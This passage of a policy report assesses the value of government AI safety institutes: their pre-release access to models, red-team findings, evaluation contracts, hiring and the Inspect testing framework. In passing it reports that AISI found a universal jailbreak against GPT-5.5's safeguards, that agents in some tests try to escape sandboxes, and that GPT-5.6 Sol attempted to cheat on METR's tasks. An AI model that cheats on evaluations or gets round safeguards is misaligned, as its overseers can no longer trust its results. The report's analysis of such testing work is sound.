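The institutes welcomed the publicity. NIST promoted both accounts as examples of concrete security improvements, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanked the companies for the access that made the work possible. The companies' praise for the institutes is weak evidence, but their admissions of specific flaws, such as the false note, are more credible. The institutes very likely got many flaws fixed sooner, and they may have prompted a few repairs,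 such as Anthropic's restructuring, that would otherwise have taken much longer.

### The same models in other hands

METR and Apollo tested some of the same models, so it is possible to compare their access with the institutes' access.

| Model and tester | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1: both institutes | Early version without all its safeguards and with faults in using tools | A "limited period" before release | Joint report 13 days after release, without AISI's biology results |
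| o1: Apollo | No access to hidden reasoning | Between October and early December 2024 | Own report, with a summary in the system card |
| o1: METR | Earlier version, with little information about its training | Between October and early December 2024 | Own report, with a summary in the system card |
| GPT-5: AISI | Helpful-only versions, prototype safeguards and the monitors' reasoning | From May 2025 to the August release | Described by OpenAI in September |
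| GPT-5: METR | The model's reasoning | Four weeks before release | Own report, after OpenAI's approval |

The institutes had no obvious advantage on o1. They had to adapt their software because the model often formatted its answers wrongly or misused its tools. METR had similar trouble and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious.

AISI had more time than METR and much more information about the safeguards on GPT-5, but it was trying to break those safeguards. METR was assessing what the model could do by itself, so it needed to see the model's reasoning more than the design of OpenAI's filters. The two kinds of access are therefore hard to rank.

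By June 2026 METR was getting most of what AISI had asked for in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and, according to METR (2026), information about incidents inside the company. Testers evidently didn't have to be part of a government to get deep access, at least from OpenAI and at a time when developers were used to government testers.

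OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, and METR acknowledged that the company could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR had worked under the same terms on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed after OpenAI's review, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some details about an interim report that METR had sent the company six days before the release. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

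It is less clear what the institutes may publish. When NIST announced CAISI's new agreements in May 2026, it did not say whether a company could block a report. The institutes also have their own reasons for secrecy. AISI withheld its biology results for both Sonnet and o1, while the American institute published its own.

### Hacking tests in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic also launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Anthropic therefore did not need AISI's tests to know that the model was good at hacking. But Epoch AI also notes that sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating, so the public had reason to want a second opinion.

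UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model clearly outperformed earlier ones, especially on simulated attacks with many steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

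A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the test showed that a second company had a model capable of the whole attack, which mattered to anyone who expected Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos to give defenders a long head start. Few other organisations could have made that comparison, because access to Mythos was limited.

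AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also did substantially better than AISI's February trend, in which cyber capabilities doubled every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. None of the simulated networks had active defenders, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

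The capability results don't seem to have changed what Anthropic did, since it had already restricted Mythos. AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards did lead to changes. Its red team took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

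### Reaching more companies

CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI extended American government testing beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. They allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which advises on AI and national security. AISI had agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and it announced another with Microsoft on the same day CAISI announced its agreements.

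Private evaluators had done less at these companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. The 12 that METR produced in partnership with a developer were all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR did examine Google's and Meta's internal models for its risk report in early 2026, so Google DeepMind had already had some outside scrutiny. For Microsoft and xAI, government agreements probably led to outside testing before release that METR would not have done at the time.

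NIST gave no results for any of the three companies when it announced the agreements. It described "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements but gave no examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found anything the developers had missed.

### Secrets and nuclear weapons

Most of the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 involved disguised text, false notes and badly configured filters. Finding them required skilled attackers with good access, but not state secrets. The same was true of the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's monitoring systems.

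Nuclear weapons are different because a private evaluator cannot lawfully obtain much of the information needed to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that detects nuclear misuse. Anthropic has used it on conversations with Claude and said that early data suggested it worked well. It also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Here the government clearly supplied something that METR, Apollo or a university could not. But it did so through a weapons agency, so a state could make this contribution without an AI testing institute.

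An institute can bring such knowledge into routine testing. AISI argues that detailed models of how someone might cause harm often require highly sensitive information about methods and attackers. In the o1 test, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped the American institute with biology, and the security agencies helped with hacking. A company could approach each agency itself, but an institute with its own AI researchers can turn what the specialists know into a test and repeat it on the next model. The 2026 agreements made this easier by allowing classified tests, though the public will probably never see the findings.

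### Short tests and missing results

Companies could always refuse testing. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). When companies agreed, the tests could still be too short. After both joint tests in 2024, the institutes warned that users would probably discover techniques that institute staff had not had time to find.

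Deep access does not guarantee a clear answer either. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

There is also little public information about most government testing. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but its *Updates on AISI's work* lists only two reports from before then with "pre-deployment evaluation" in the title, along with a study that included an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. Other findings become public only if a developer includes them in a system card or describes them later.

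This secrecy can lead outsiders to overestimate the share of government tests that are useful and underestimate the number. Suppose, with invented figures, that institutes run 40 tests and 10 of them lead a developer to fix something. Companies like to describe problems they have solved, so the public hears about 6 of those 10 tests but only 3 of the other 30. An outsider would see 9 tests, 6 of which led to a fix, and might conclude that two-thirds of government tests improve a model, when the true share is a quarter. The outsider would also count only 6 useful tests instead of 10.

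National-security secrecy makes the second error worse. If the institutes withhold their most alarming biological or cyber findings, the missing cases could be the most valuable ones. Secrecy also makes the lack of published results from CAISI's agreements only weak evidence that the agreements achieved nothing.

The most important number for judging what AISI's testing added is how many of the same flaws the developer's own testers found independently, and publishing more fixes would not provide it. If AISI reported 12 flaws and the company's staff had already found 8 of them, AISI's testing would have added at most 4. OpenAI and Anthropic did not give this number in their September 2025 accounts. Beaumont says AISI's biosecurity work with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, so that total is an upper limit on how many only AISI would have found.

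## What did public money pay for, and what did it draw away from others?

Public money pays for tests of AI models, the specialists who write them and the volunteers who take part. In 2024 and 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed at least 17 contracts for such work, worth about £19 million in total. Someone else would probably have paid for some of this work, and some of the people employed on it were already testing models elsewhere. Government funding cannot buy permission to test an unreleased model, because the developer decides who may do so.

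### Why private buyers pay for too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and the owner can't easily keep anyone out. A published test is a good example. Suppose a biology test costs £400,000 to build and ten organisations would each gain £100,000 from having it (the gains are invented). Together they would gain £1 million, so someone should build it. But no single organisation gains enough to pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others. The test is worth building if

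**b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c**

where each *b* is one organisation's benefit and *c* is the cost. A private buyer compares *c* only with its own *b*.

Ian Hogarth applied this reasoning to countries when he told TIME that work on AI safety is "a global public good". When AISI finds a flaw and a developer fixes it, the fix protects people in France as much as the British taxpayers who paid for the test, so governments have a reason to spend too little, too. IFP argues that CAISI should produce "answers the market won't".

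Private money does pay for some evaluations. Developers' safety policies give them a reason to fund tests of their own models, and IFP assigned few staff to general capability tests in its plan for CAISI because it thinks industry already does them very well. Developers can also share costs, as they did when they set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at more than $10 million. One grant went to the University of Illinois to test the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer.

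AISI keeps many of its tests private, so universities can't use them. In these cases, the public benefits from repaired safeguards or published trends instead. That can still justify public money, but the benefit depends on AISI telling someone what it found.

Another argument for public spending is that government can be a first customer for new companies. A start-up that wants to sell tests for dangerous capabilities must hire specialists before it has any sales. An early government contract covers part of that cost and reassures later customers. AISI had this in mind when it hired the consultancy Capgemini for £1.875 million in December 2024. DSIT (2025), the science department that includes AISI, wrote in the contract notice that the institute wanted to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". But Capgemini is a large multinational that hardly needed a first customer, and its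 contract lasted just over three months, so AISI's smaller suppliers are a better test of the argument.

### Where the £19 million went

| What AISI bought | Suppliers | Contract value |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking and autonomy, including simulated networks | Rethink Priorities, SpecOps, Hack The Box | £7.1 million |
| Participants for human studies | Prolific | £5.0 million |
| A fund for outside evaluations | Smarter Society | £2.3 million |
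| Attacks on safeguards and related tests | Pattern Labs, Gray Swan, Faculty, Trail of Bits, Turing Innovations | £2.0 million |
| General help with developing evaluations | Capgemini | £1.9 million |
| Chemistry and biology tests | Deloitte, FutureHouse | £0.6 million |
| A review of AISI's own methods | SaferAI | £0.06 million |

These figures are contract values, and actual spending may differ. The list is probably incomplete, because DSIT sometimes publishes awards late. Its notice for Smarter Society appeared almost a year after the work began. Spread over the 21 months from January 2024, £19 million is about £11 million a year, or a sixth of AISI's current budget.

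Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, received the most money. Its first contract paid £545,000 for hacking puzzles that each test one skill an attacker would need (DSIT, 2025). DSIT later gave it a contract worth £5 million, twice the department's initial estimate (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025).

AISI paid two companies to build simulated networks for AI agents to attack. SpecOps, based in Seattle, had a £999,600 contract to model a company's network. According to DSIT (2025), it also had to supply, for each task, a solution proving the task was possible, an automatic marker, and an estimate of the skill a person would need. It was not allowed to test the tasks on any model that kept logs. The procurement site Stotles lists a £590,500 contract for Hack The Box to simulate critical infrastructure, with much the same requirements.

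In 2026 AISI tested models on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control system, which probably came from these two contracts. If so, the pair cost about £1.6 million, or $2.1 million. That is more than half of the two early grants that Apollo Research received from philanthropists, but an eighth of METR's grant from the Audacious Project. METR could have afforded the networks if it had made hacking a priority, but Apollo would have had to give up much of its other work.

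The contract with Prolific, which recruits people for online research, was mainly a way to run many studies with many participants. DSIT (2025) expected about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 participants for roughly four hours each, plus 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people. Most of the studies in this second group would have about 1,000 participants, and the largest could have 25,000. The uplift studies would on average be twice as large as OpenAI's biology trial of January 2024. AISI didn't invent the method or the recruitment platform, but £5 million would let it repeat such experiments as new models appeared. These figures were planned, and AISI may have run fewer studies.

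DSIT (2024) records £235,084 for FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, to develop biology tests in which models could use tools. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records that the institute paid Deloitte £400,000 for a suite of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks. AISI also paid SaferAI, the non-profit that had scored developers' safety policies, £63,543 to review the institute's own methods for assessing risk (DSIT, 2025).

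### The bounty

In November 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered to pay anyone who could build good tests of autonomous behaviour, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet, or better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and recover from errors. Its *evals bounty* gave applicants £2,000 for computing if their design passed the first stage, then £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. AISI based the payments on £100 to £200 per hour of development, so a typical task would have taken roughly 30 to 75 hours.

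More people applied for AISI's bounty than it expected, and it extended the first deadline by two weeks. That suggests some people were willing to build tests but had nobody paying them to do it. But the bounty relied on earlier work by others. AISI thanked METR for its guidance and pointed applicants to the 2023 pilot study of agents and to a starter guide by Apollo.

Two weeks before the bounty's launch, AISI hired a company, Smarter Society, to run a fund for buying outside evaluations. AISI wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). The contract ended on 31 March 2025, two weeks after the bounty's last deadline, so the fund may well have paid the winners. A sum of £2.3 million would have bought about 135 of the most expensive tasks at £17,000 each, including computing. The number AISI bought is unknown. AISI lists a blog post launching the bounty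 but none announcing winners.

### Grants for other safety research

AISI's best-known grants mostly paid for work other than evaluation. Its first programme, on "systemic" safety, funded ways to protect society from AI failures and misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so the programme cost at most £4 million. AISI distinguished this programme from the bounty, describing evaluation as only one part of reducing risk.

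The Challenge Fund also offered grants of up to £200,000. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control among the fund's aims. Some of the research it funds could produce new tests, particularly of safeguards, but counting the whole fund as evaluation money would be wrong.

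The Alignment Project is larger than either. It funds research on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. By February 2026 it had £27 million, some of it from other funders, and had chosen 60 projects. The AI Security Institute says grants for 2025 range from £50,000 to £1 million each. Adding the Alignment Project to all 17 evaluation contracts would more than double the apparent support for evaluation.

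Two other contracts could be mistaken for AISI spending on model testing. RAND Europe received £348,959 from AISI to develop ways of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure, not to test models (DSIT, 2026). In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory won £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). That centre is outside AISI and supports the wider business of checking AI products.

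CAISI's budget is too small for it to have spent on the same scale. IFP's plan for a fully funded CAISI would set aside 10% of staff and overhead costs, about $7 million a year, for contracts and grants. IFP also suggests that other American agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, which would make it a supplier as well as a customer. The European Union's AI Office is also a customer, through its contract with METR.

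### Did AISI create a market?

In the first three months of 2024, AISI awarded five contracts without competition. Trail of Bits, which had already built hacking tests for the taskforce, got a contract worth £255,600 for DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). Turing Innovations got one worth £160,750 for DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. The other three went to FutureHouse, Gray Swan and Pattern Labs. For several of the five, officials justified the award by saying that only one supplier could do the work. Either there was hardly a market yet, or officials in a hurry found this the quickest way to hire someone they already knew.

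Four suppliers bid for the biology benchmarks in July 2024. A year later, 18 bid for the contract that Rethink Priorities won, and 13 of them were small or medium-sized. The increase may not mean that the market was growing, because the second contract was worth more than 12 times as much and covered a different subject. The bidders may also have grown because developers were buying tests. The histories of individual suppliers are better evidence of what AISI's money did.

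Gray Swan's founders were experts before AISI paid them. Gray Swan (2024) listed among its leaders two Carnegie Mellon academics and two founders of the Center for AI Safety. The academics, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, had helped write the 2023 study that found universal jailbreaks by computer search. In January 2024, six months before the company's public launch, AISI gave it £128,770 for eight weeks' work on safeguards and hacking tests (DSIT, 2024). A second contract paid £440,000 for private hacking challenges and for benchmarks of how easily attackers could get past an AI agent's safeguards (DSIT, 2024).

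Gray Swan released AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful behaviour by agents, in October 2024, during the second contract. That month, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, Forbes described the company as protecting models for firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 Gray Swan and AISI ran a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. Sponsorship from Google DeepMind and Anthropic raised the prize pool to $170,000, and the American institute helped with judging. Participants found 62,000 vulnerabilities, according to Beaumont.

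By May 2026, Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, and 11 recent system cards cited its work. These figures come from the company's own announcement of $40 million from investors, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). AISI's two contracts were worth about $760,000, less than 2% of what the investors put in, but they came much earlier, when a small amount would have mattered more.

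Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, followed a similar path. It was founded in Israel in 2023 and won its first AISI contract in February 2024. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) valued the contract at £195,434, and Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, later listed it at £293,151. In September 2024, AISI agreed to pay the company another £459,875 to develop new attacks on AI systems and defences against them. DSIT (2024) required a research team that would meet an AISI researcher every week. PublicTechnology noted that the company's LinkedIn profile still described it as "operating in stealth mode".

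A year later the company had $80 million from investors, 25 employees and millions of dollars in revenue, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. OpenAI and Anthropic were customers. Irregular (2025) said that both Anthropic and the British government used SOLVE, its system for scoring how hard a hacking task is. Irregular also kept working with AISI, and in 2026 they published a joint study of computing budgets in hacking tests.

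Neither company owes its existence to AISI. Both had the necessary skills before their first contract, and both soon had customers who needed tests for their own reasons. AISI may have been the first customer of either, since it is unclear who else was paying them in early 2024. I take the later investment as evidence only that AISI had chosen capable suppliers.

 AISI most likely helped them grow some months sooner and steered part of their work towards its own priorities, such as private hacking tests.

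Faculty, an established AI company, had tested safeguards with AISI in 2023. DSIT (2024) paid it £298,630 to map the ways an attacker might get past the protections on closed models. AISI was buying expertise, and Faculty would have survived without the sale.

### Whom the institutes hired

Hiring could take more away from others than contracts could, because few people in 2023 knew how to test advanced models. TIME wrote that AISI had "poached" well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, its research leaders included Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, and Jade Leung was its chief technology officer. Irving came from Google DeepMind and Leung from OpenAI, while Gal and Summerfield were Oxford professors.

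AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times. That is high for the British civil service and about the same as the salary IFP assumed for technical staff at CAISI. Leading developers offer far more, and many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Non-profits would have found it harder than developers to outbid AISI, since its top salary for these staff is within the range Apollo budgeted in 2023 for the total cost of adding a researcher.

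People who gave up a lot of money to test models for the government might also have accepted a modest salary from METR or Apollo, which makes it more likely that AISI drew them away from such groups. However, Xander Davies of the red team chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. If that job would have been building products, AISI brought a new person into the field.

How much an institute adds to the field depends on whom it hires and whether their old employers replace them. Suppose an institute hires 100 researchers, 40 of whom would otherwise have tested models elsewhere. If their old employers fill half of those 40 posts with newcomers to the field, 20 posts stay empty and the field gains 80 people overall. If 80 of the 100 would otherwise have tested models elsewhere and employers replace only a quarter of them, 60 posts stay empty and the field gains only 40.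 Newcomers also need time to become as useful as the people they replace.

Knowing which example is closer to the truth would take a count of where AISI's staff worked before and where they went afterwards, because a few famous names aren't enough to show it. Some staff described their job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. Those who move to METR or a developer's safety team will take their training with them, so part of the loss to other evaluators will be temporary. But if others go on to make models more capable, the field will be smaller than AISI's headcount suggests.

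Universities probably lost less than the list of senior hires implies, because Gal kept his Oxford post. But a professor who splits the week between two employers has less time for students, and a university lab may lose the projects those students would have done.

### Competition for contractors and access

There is little sign that AISI's contract with Pattern Labs delayed the company's work for developers. It could have, because the contract required a research team for six to nine months and the whole company had only 25 employees even in September 2025. However, OpenAI cited the company's tests in its o3 system card, published in April 2025, two months before the AISI contract ended. Investors' money then allowed the company to hire more people, so extra demand from AISI probably increased the supply of testing after a year or so.

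Money can't quickly expand access to models, because the time before a release is short and a developer's staff must answer every tester's questions. Even so, METR and Apollo tested o1 alongside both institutes, and METR tested GPT-5 while AISI was working on its safeguards, so the established evaluators don't seem to have lost access. If a developer turned away a smaller group because it was already busy with AISI, that wouldn't appear in a system card, so some displacement may have gone unnoticed.

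### Who else might have paid

Donors were the most likely alternative to AISI as a source of funding. METR's Audacious grant, Apollo's two early grants and the AI Safety Fund add up to about $31 million, compared with about $25 million for AISI's 17 contracts. To replace the contracts, these funders would have had to give about four-fifths more. Other donors are also interested in AI safety, so donors could have covered the difference, but they would have had to deliberately decide to spend much more on testing.

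Public money could also have discouraged donors by making their help seem unnecessary, though the few visible examples suggest it didn't. Google DeepMind and Anthropic added money to AISI's contest with Gray Swan, and other funders joined the Alignment Project. But both companies might have sponsored a similar contest without AISI, and we can infer little about donors' interest in evaluation from their funding of alignment research.

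Investors would probably have supported Gray Swan and Irregular anyway, since both had something to sell to developers. Investors had less reason to pay for a long series of uplift studies or for biology tests that AISI would keep private. A foundation could have funded the uplift studies, and METR's experience with confidential information suggests that a non-profit could have kept private tests secure. The £5 million for study participants is the item on AISI's list for which another funder is hardest to identify, because it paid for repeating known experiments on a scale that no earlier funder had attempted.

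## How much did the free software from the UK institute matter?

In May 2024, AISI also released for free a program it had built, Inspect, on which it runs nearly all its automated tests. Within two years, METR, Apollo Research and CAISI were using it too. METR and Apollo already had working tools of their own, so Inspect's contribution depends on how much work it saved and on what evaluators could do together once they shared a tool.

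### A hacking puzzle in Inspect

A test in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset lists the tasks, each with an input for the model and a target, such as the right answer. The solver is the procedure that produces the model's answer, and the scorer compares that answer with the target. For a simple quiz, the solver may just send each question to the model.

An agentic test needs more machinery. UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation uses a capture-the-flag puzzle as an example. Inspect takes a puzzle from the dataset and copies its files into a sandbox, an isolated environment that works like a separate computer. The solver is a ready-made agent that prompts the model to explore the system and find the flag, and gives it tools for typing commands and running Python code. When the model issues a command, such as one to list files, Inspect sends it into the sandbox from outside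 and returns the output to the model, which then chooses its next step. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or the exchange reaches 30 messages. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the flag. If it doesn't, the model can try again, up to three attempts in all.

Inspect records the messages, commands and scores in a log. By reading it, a researcher can often tell whether a model scored zero because it lacked the skill or because a tool broke. To run the same puzzle on another company's model, the researcher only has to change the model's name.

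Evaluators use a sandbox because an agent with a command line could damage their systems, and some of AISI's tests ask the agent to try to escape. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, existing sandboxes might run Python code securely but cut the agent off from files or the internet, which many realistic tasks require. AISI published three add-ons, ranging from simple containers to virtual machines for high-risk tests, and a guide to choosing between them.

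### Ready-made tests and a manual

Inspect is a framework and comes with few tests of its own. Most published benchmarks are released as research code that nobody maintains, so each organisation used to write its own version and keep it in-house. In *Announcing Inspect Evals* (November 2024), JJ Allaire, who leads Inspect's development, blamed this for duplicated work and a lack of peer review. The announcement introduced a shared collection that AISI had put together with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection let anyone run benchmarks such as Cybench with a single command.

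Inspect Evals had more than 70 tests by July 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, maintained it under contract to AISI from January 2025. By September 2026, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the maintainer was Generality Labs, another London non-profit.

In June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything else an evaluation team needs. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the work into five layers: writing tests, isolating them, controlling and auditing calls to the companies' models, giving researchers machines and data to work on, and running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. A new institute could copy the whole design. The Playbook came out too recently to have had much effect on the field's growth up to 2026.

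### Why Apollo and METR switched

Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework when it began a three-month trial of Inspect in 2024. Its account, *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, explains why it hesitated. Apollo would lose control over basic design choices, new features might take longer to arrive, and a general tool could be more cumbersome than one made for a single team. Moving the existing tests could also take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

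But Apollo was tired of solving problems that every evaluator had to solve, and had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software. It expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that "would take us months to build ourselves". Allaire's team also impressed Apollo during the trial, often answering complex questions within hours and adding many requested features by the next morning. Apollo stopped using its own framework for new tests.

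METR's tool, Vivaria, was ahead of Inspect in some ways. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024), last updated that August, lists features that only Vivaria had at the time. A researcher could return an agent to an earlier point in a run, change its settings and continue from there, or hold each action until a person approved it. Vivaria could also limit an agent's spending and time. Inspect's more mundane advantages were that it handled simple question sets as well as agents, and saved logs in a standard format that a researcher could send to anyone. Vivaria's users had to log in to the same server to share results.

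METR had its own evaluation platform, Vivaria, but switched to Inspect. On its Vivaria page, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down work on new Vivaria features. In AISI's Playbook announcement, Mischa Spiegelmock of METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR also contributes code to Inspect and has built its own cloud platform on top of it.

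These two decisions are better evidence than endorsements, because both organisations gave up software that worked and took on the work of switching. The number of people who had contributed code to Inspect also rose from about 50 in November 2024 to more than 240 in June 2026, though some may have fixed only a single bug. AISI says other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxes, and it helped CAISI set up the sandboxes. An AISI researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact says CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals.

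### Do the developers use it?

In *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a write-up of a talk by Allaire, Husain (2025) called Inspect the "framework of choice" for many of the largest AI companies and named Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok (xAI's model). The companies' own documents support a narrower claim.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that the company used Inspect to run Cybench. Eight months later, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a new Cybench score without naming the software, though xAI may still have used Inspect. The later card also describes an internal auditing tool built from Petri, Anthropic's free software for testing models for deception and similar tendencies. Petri is built on Inspect, as The Decoder reported when Petri launched in October 2025. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

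At least one part of Anthropic's testing therefore runs on Inspect, and probably part of xAI's does too. That is a much smaller role than being either company's main framework. Husain gives no example of a test that Google DeepMind ran on Inspect.

Academic use is easier to confirm, because researchers describe the software they use. The toolkit in *BenchMarker* (2026), which finds flaws in multiple-choice tests, runs on Inspect, and the paper notes that another benchmark project, AstaBench, does too. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) also used Inspect but described it as "not yet a universal standard in the field".

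### What they would have used instead

Other open-source AI evaluation tools existed before Inspect, although Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) described it as the first. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had released its evaluation harness years earlier. Stanford University published HELM, a framework for comparing models on many benchmarks, in 2022, and OpenAI released OpenAI Evals in 2023. These tools mainly ran question sets, so a team that wanted to give an agent a computer to work on still had to build much of the software itself, as METR and Apollo had done.

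Other agent frameworks came later. *READY or Not* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, lists two alongside Inspect: Harbor, which packages each task with a script that checks the result, and AgentBeats, a platform for comparing agents. Without Inspect, one of these might have become the common tool, or METR, which had already published a standard format for agent tasks, might have developed Vivaria for wider use.

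Inspect gave METR and Apollo little that they could not have built themselves, and at first it lacked some things METR already had. It did more for people who had no framework. With Inspect, a doctoral student or a new government institute could run an agent test that previously took an experienced engineer to set up.

### How much time did it save?

The only direct evidence on time comes from Apollo, which put building the features itself at "months" and moving its tests at "weeks". The rest of any rough estimate has to be guesswork.

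We assume that ten specialist teams used Inspect for the two years to the end of 2026, and that each avoided six person-months a year of work on its own framework but spent one person-month moving to Inspect. We also assume that another 100 small groups saved half a person-month each over the whole period, and that supporting all these outside users took two full-time engineers. We leave out AISI's own use because it needed a tool whether or not it shared one.

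The right-hand column assumes that, without Inspect, an equally good rival would have appeared after one year. The specialist teams would then have moved to the rival, which would have taken the same amount of work as moving to Inspect, so that work cancels out. The rival's engineers would also have supported users in the second year.

| Person-months | No rival by end of 2026 | Rival after one year |
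|---|---|---|
| Specialist teams: framework work avoided | 120 | 60 |
| Specialist teams: moving to Inspect | −10 | 0 |
| Small groups | 50 | 25 |
| Supporting outside users | −48 | −24 |
| Net saving | 112 | 61 |

IFP allows $350,000 a year for a technical employee. At that rate, 112 person-months are worth about $3.3 million and 61 are worth about $1.8 million. Both amounts are small compared with AISI's annual budget of about $88 million.

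The estimate depends more on how much work each team saved than on the rival. The two totals would be 232 and 121 if each specialist team saved twelve person-months a year, but 32 and 21 if each saved only two.

Sharing benchmarks through Inspect Evals would also save some work. If five organisations would otherwise each have converted the same 20 benchmarks, sharing would cut the number of conversions from 100 to 20. At half a person-month per conversion, that would save 40 person-months, minus the time users spend checking that the shared versions work.

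On these assumptions, Inspect saved the equivalent of a few engineers' work. That is useful in a field where Apollo had 15 staff in mid-2024, but it can't explain much of the growth in evaluation.

### The value of a common format

A shared log format also makes some research possible, so hours saved are an incomplete measure of the software's value. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a search for faults in agent benchmarks, such as broken tools and tasks that a model could pass by guessing. The researchers considered only benchmarks with an Inspect version, so that one program could read the records of every run. If each benchmark had used a different log format, they would have had to write a converter for each one first.

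Apollo thought the benefits would grow as more evaluators adopted Inspect, since teams on the same framework can exchange tests and compare code. Inspect probably mattered most as a shared framework. A rival released a year later could have provided the same benefit, but teams would have had another year to build up tests in incompatible formats.

Evaluators no longer all need to use the same tool, though. UK AISI lists tests written for Harbor among those that Inspect can run, using an adapter from Meridian Labs, a non-profit that now develops Inspect jointly with AISI. Meridian based the adapter on work by an outside contributor, who reports on the funding site Manifund that 56 of their changes to Inspect and related projects were accepted in seven months. If one person can connect two formats as part of seven months' work, having two standards causes only modest difficulty.

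A shared tool can also spread mistakes. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive warn in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) that an error in a test could reach everyone who uses it, and that evaluators who all run the same collection may overlook abilities it doesn't cover. The three worked at Arcadia Impact, which maintained the collection.

### Trouble with upkeep

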